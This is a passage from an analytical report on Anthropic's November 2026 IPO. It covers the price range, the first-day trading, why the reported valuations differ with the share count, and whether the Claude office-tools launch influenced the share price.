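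### From the price range to the first day of trading

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) describes the terms Anthropic proposed. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cover the sale and the first day of trading.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Shares and price |
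|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic files publicly for the IPO | Both left blank |
| November 9 | A representative emails terms to banks, then withdraws them as incorrect | About 866.7 million at $70 to $80 |
| November 10 | Anthropic files its price range, begins the roadshow and presents the office tools | 825 million at $70 to $78 |
| November 18 | Anthropic sets the final price | About 980 million at $83 |
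| November 19 | Trading opens | $111.50 |
| November 19 | Trading closes | $97.17 |

According to CBS News, the offering raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO on record. The shares closed the first day 17% above the IPO price but 13% below the price at which trading opened. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

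Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of nonvoting shares privately at the IPO price to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It disclosed the plan in the filing of November 10, the same day it presented a rival to Microsoft's Excel and Google Sheets. Microsoft and Google had both already invested in Anthropic.

The first-day close of $97.17 is a poor guide to the price in later weeks. The wider market was still falling in early December, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange's shares, stood at 24,187 after another drop on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Any difference between a December price and the first-day close may therefore partly reflect the market's movement rather than anything about Anthropic, let alone Claude Sheets.

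### Why the reported valuations differ

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares, but there is more than one reasonable way to count the shares. In its filing of November 10, Anthropic expected to have about 13.1 billion shares after the IPO. That figure leaves out stock options, which let people buy shares at a set price, and many of the shares that employees will receive later. Bot Mutiny added these and got 15.9 billion.

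| Share price | With 13.1 billion shares | With 15.9 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | $0.92 trillion | $1.12 trillion |
| $78, top of the range | $1.02 trillion | $1.24 trillion |
| $83, IPO price | $1.09 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| $111.50, opening price | $1.46 trillion | $1.78 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.27 trillion | $1.55 trillion |

The values for the last three prices are slightly too low, because Anthropic later enlarged the offering. The figures in the right-hand column are slightly overstated, because people with options have to pay for their shares.

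The smaller share count matches the $1.3 trillion valuation that Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The "more than $2T" that Constantin reported for the opening price would require about 18 billion shares, more than either count. Forlini's pre-listing figure of roughly $1.4 trillion also implies about 18 billion shares at the top of the price range, so both figures may rely on a fuller count. It is unclear which extra shares that count includes.

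Mixing these figures can mislead readers. Someone who saw $2 trillion in the morning and $1.3 trillion in the evening might think Anthropic had lost a third of its value, when its shares had fallen 13%.

### Did the launch help the IPO?

Anthropic probably chose the date of the event partly with investors in mind, but the tools probably had little effect on the share price.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have planned the launch with its listing in mind. An event for hundreds of guests takes weeks to arrange, and Anthropic would have known by then that its roadshow was near. It also presented Meetings two days before it began releasing the feature, though it could have waited until everything was ready if it cared only about its customers. But Anthropic couldn't fully control the roadshow's date, because the SEC had to review its filings first. Anthropic may simply have kept to an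 event date it had already announced to guests.

Anthropic gave only product-related reasons for the launch. Vora spoke about office workers, and the launch post described the trouble of moving work between programs. The IPO could also have been a motive. US securities rules restrict how a company may promote its shares outside the official prospectus during an IPO, but they generally allow ordinary product news for customers. Anthropic would therefore have had good legal reasons not to mention the IPO even if it had planned the whole event around it.

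The filing's sentence about growing the customer base is the best evidence of a business motive. But Anthropic would need new customers even without an IPO, because it would still have to pay for its computing.

Any effect of the launch on the price is the hardest to establish, because Anthropic had no public share price on November 10. The launch can't explain the price range, since the banks had received a very similar one the day before. Traders were already betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets, and Mowshowitz used these markets to estimate that news of the third-quarter revenue had lowered that value by about 4%. The same method wouldn't work well for the office tools, because Anthropic published its price range on the day it launched them.

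By a rough calculation, the tools could explain about $3 of the $5 by which the final share price exceeded the top of the range, but only if investors became confident within eight days that a set of betas would attract 10 million subscribers. At $83 a share, with 13.1 billion shares, investors were paying about 16 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Ten million Team members would bring in $2.4 billion a year, which would be worth about $38 billion at that multiple, or $3 a share.

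### Other explanations

Anthropic had been adding office products since September 2025, and its document and slide tools were already two months old. A spreadsheet and a whiteboard were obvious next steps and would probably have arrived around the end of 2026 anyway. This explains why Anthropic built them, but not why it presented them on that Tuesday.

Anthropic also released new models on November 9, which are more likely than the office tools to have influenced investors. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay to use its models, and Mowshowitz attributed part of the third-quarter slowdown to models that people disliked. A better model addresses that problem and also improves every product that runs on it, including Sheets. The models and the tools came out a day apart, so it would be nearly impossible to separate their effects.

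The fall in AI stocks complicates things further. The Nasdaq Composite had dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Because investors were nervous, Anthropic had a reason to start with a cautious price. Several people told Forlini that the $70 to $78 range was deliberately low, so that the company could beat expectations. Lior Prosor of the venture fund Deep33 called it "a smart pricing strategy". If they were right, the final price was likely to exceed the range whatever Anthropic announced at its event.

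Trading on November 19 also shows how much the market's general mood mattered. The Nasdaq Composite was up 1.5% just after the market opened, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. By the end of the day, major US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows and Anthropic's shares had lost slightly more than half their early gain, though nothing about Claude's office tools had changed in those hours.

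### The optimists and the doubters

The first analysts to rate the shares were mostly enthusiastic. Needham, an investment bank, recommended buying them and set a target price of $150. The average target across five "buy" ratings was about $116, or 19% above the first close. These analysts worked at firms that had no part in selling the shares, which makes their optimism somewhat more credible. Analysts at the 22 banks that helped sell the shares usually wait a few weeks before publishing ratings.

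Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global began covering the company without a rating or price target. Dina reported that some investors were worried about growth, citing the same drop from 144% to 47%. According to Stan, Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research called the listing a critical step in reassuring the market about AI, but "really just the beginning".

The research firm New Constructs was far more pessimistic, saying in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $11 a share. The office tools came out later, but they would be unlikely to change such a low estimate. Anthropic's computing commitments average about $45 billion a year over two decades, and revenue from 10 million Team members would cover about 5% of that yearly amount.
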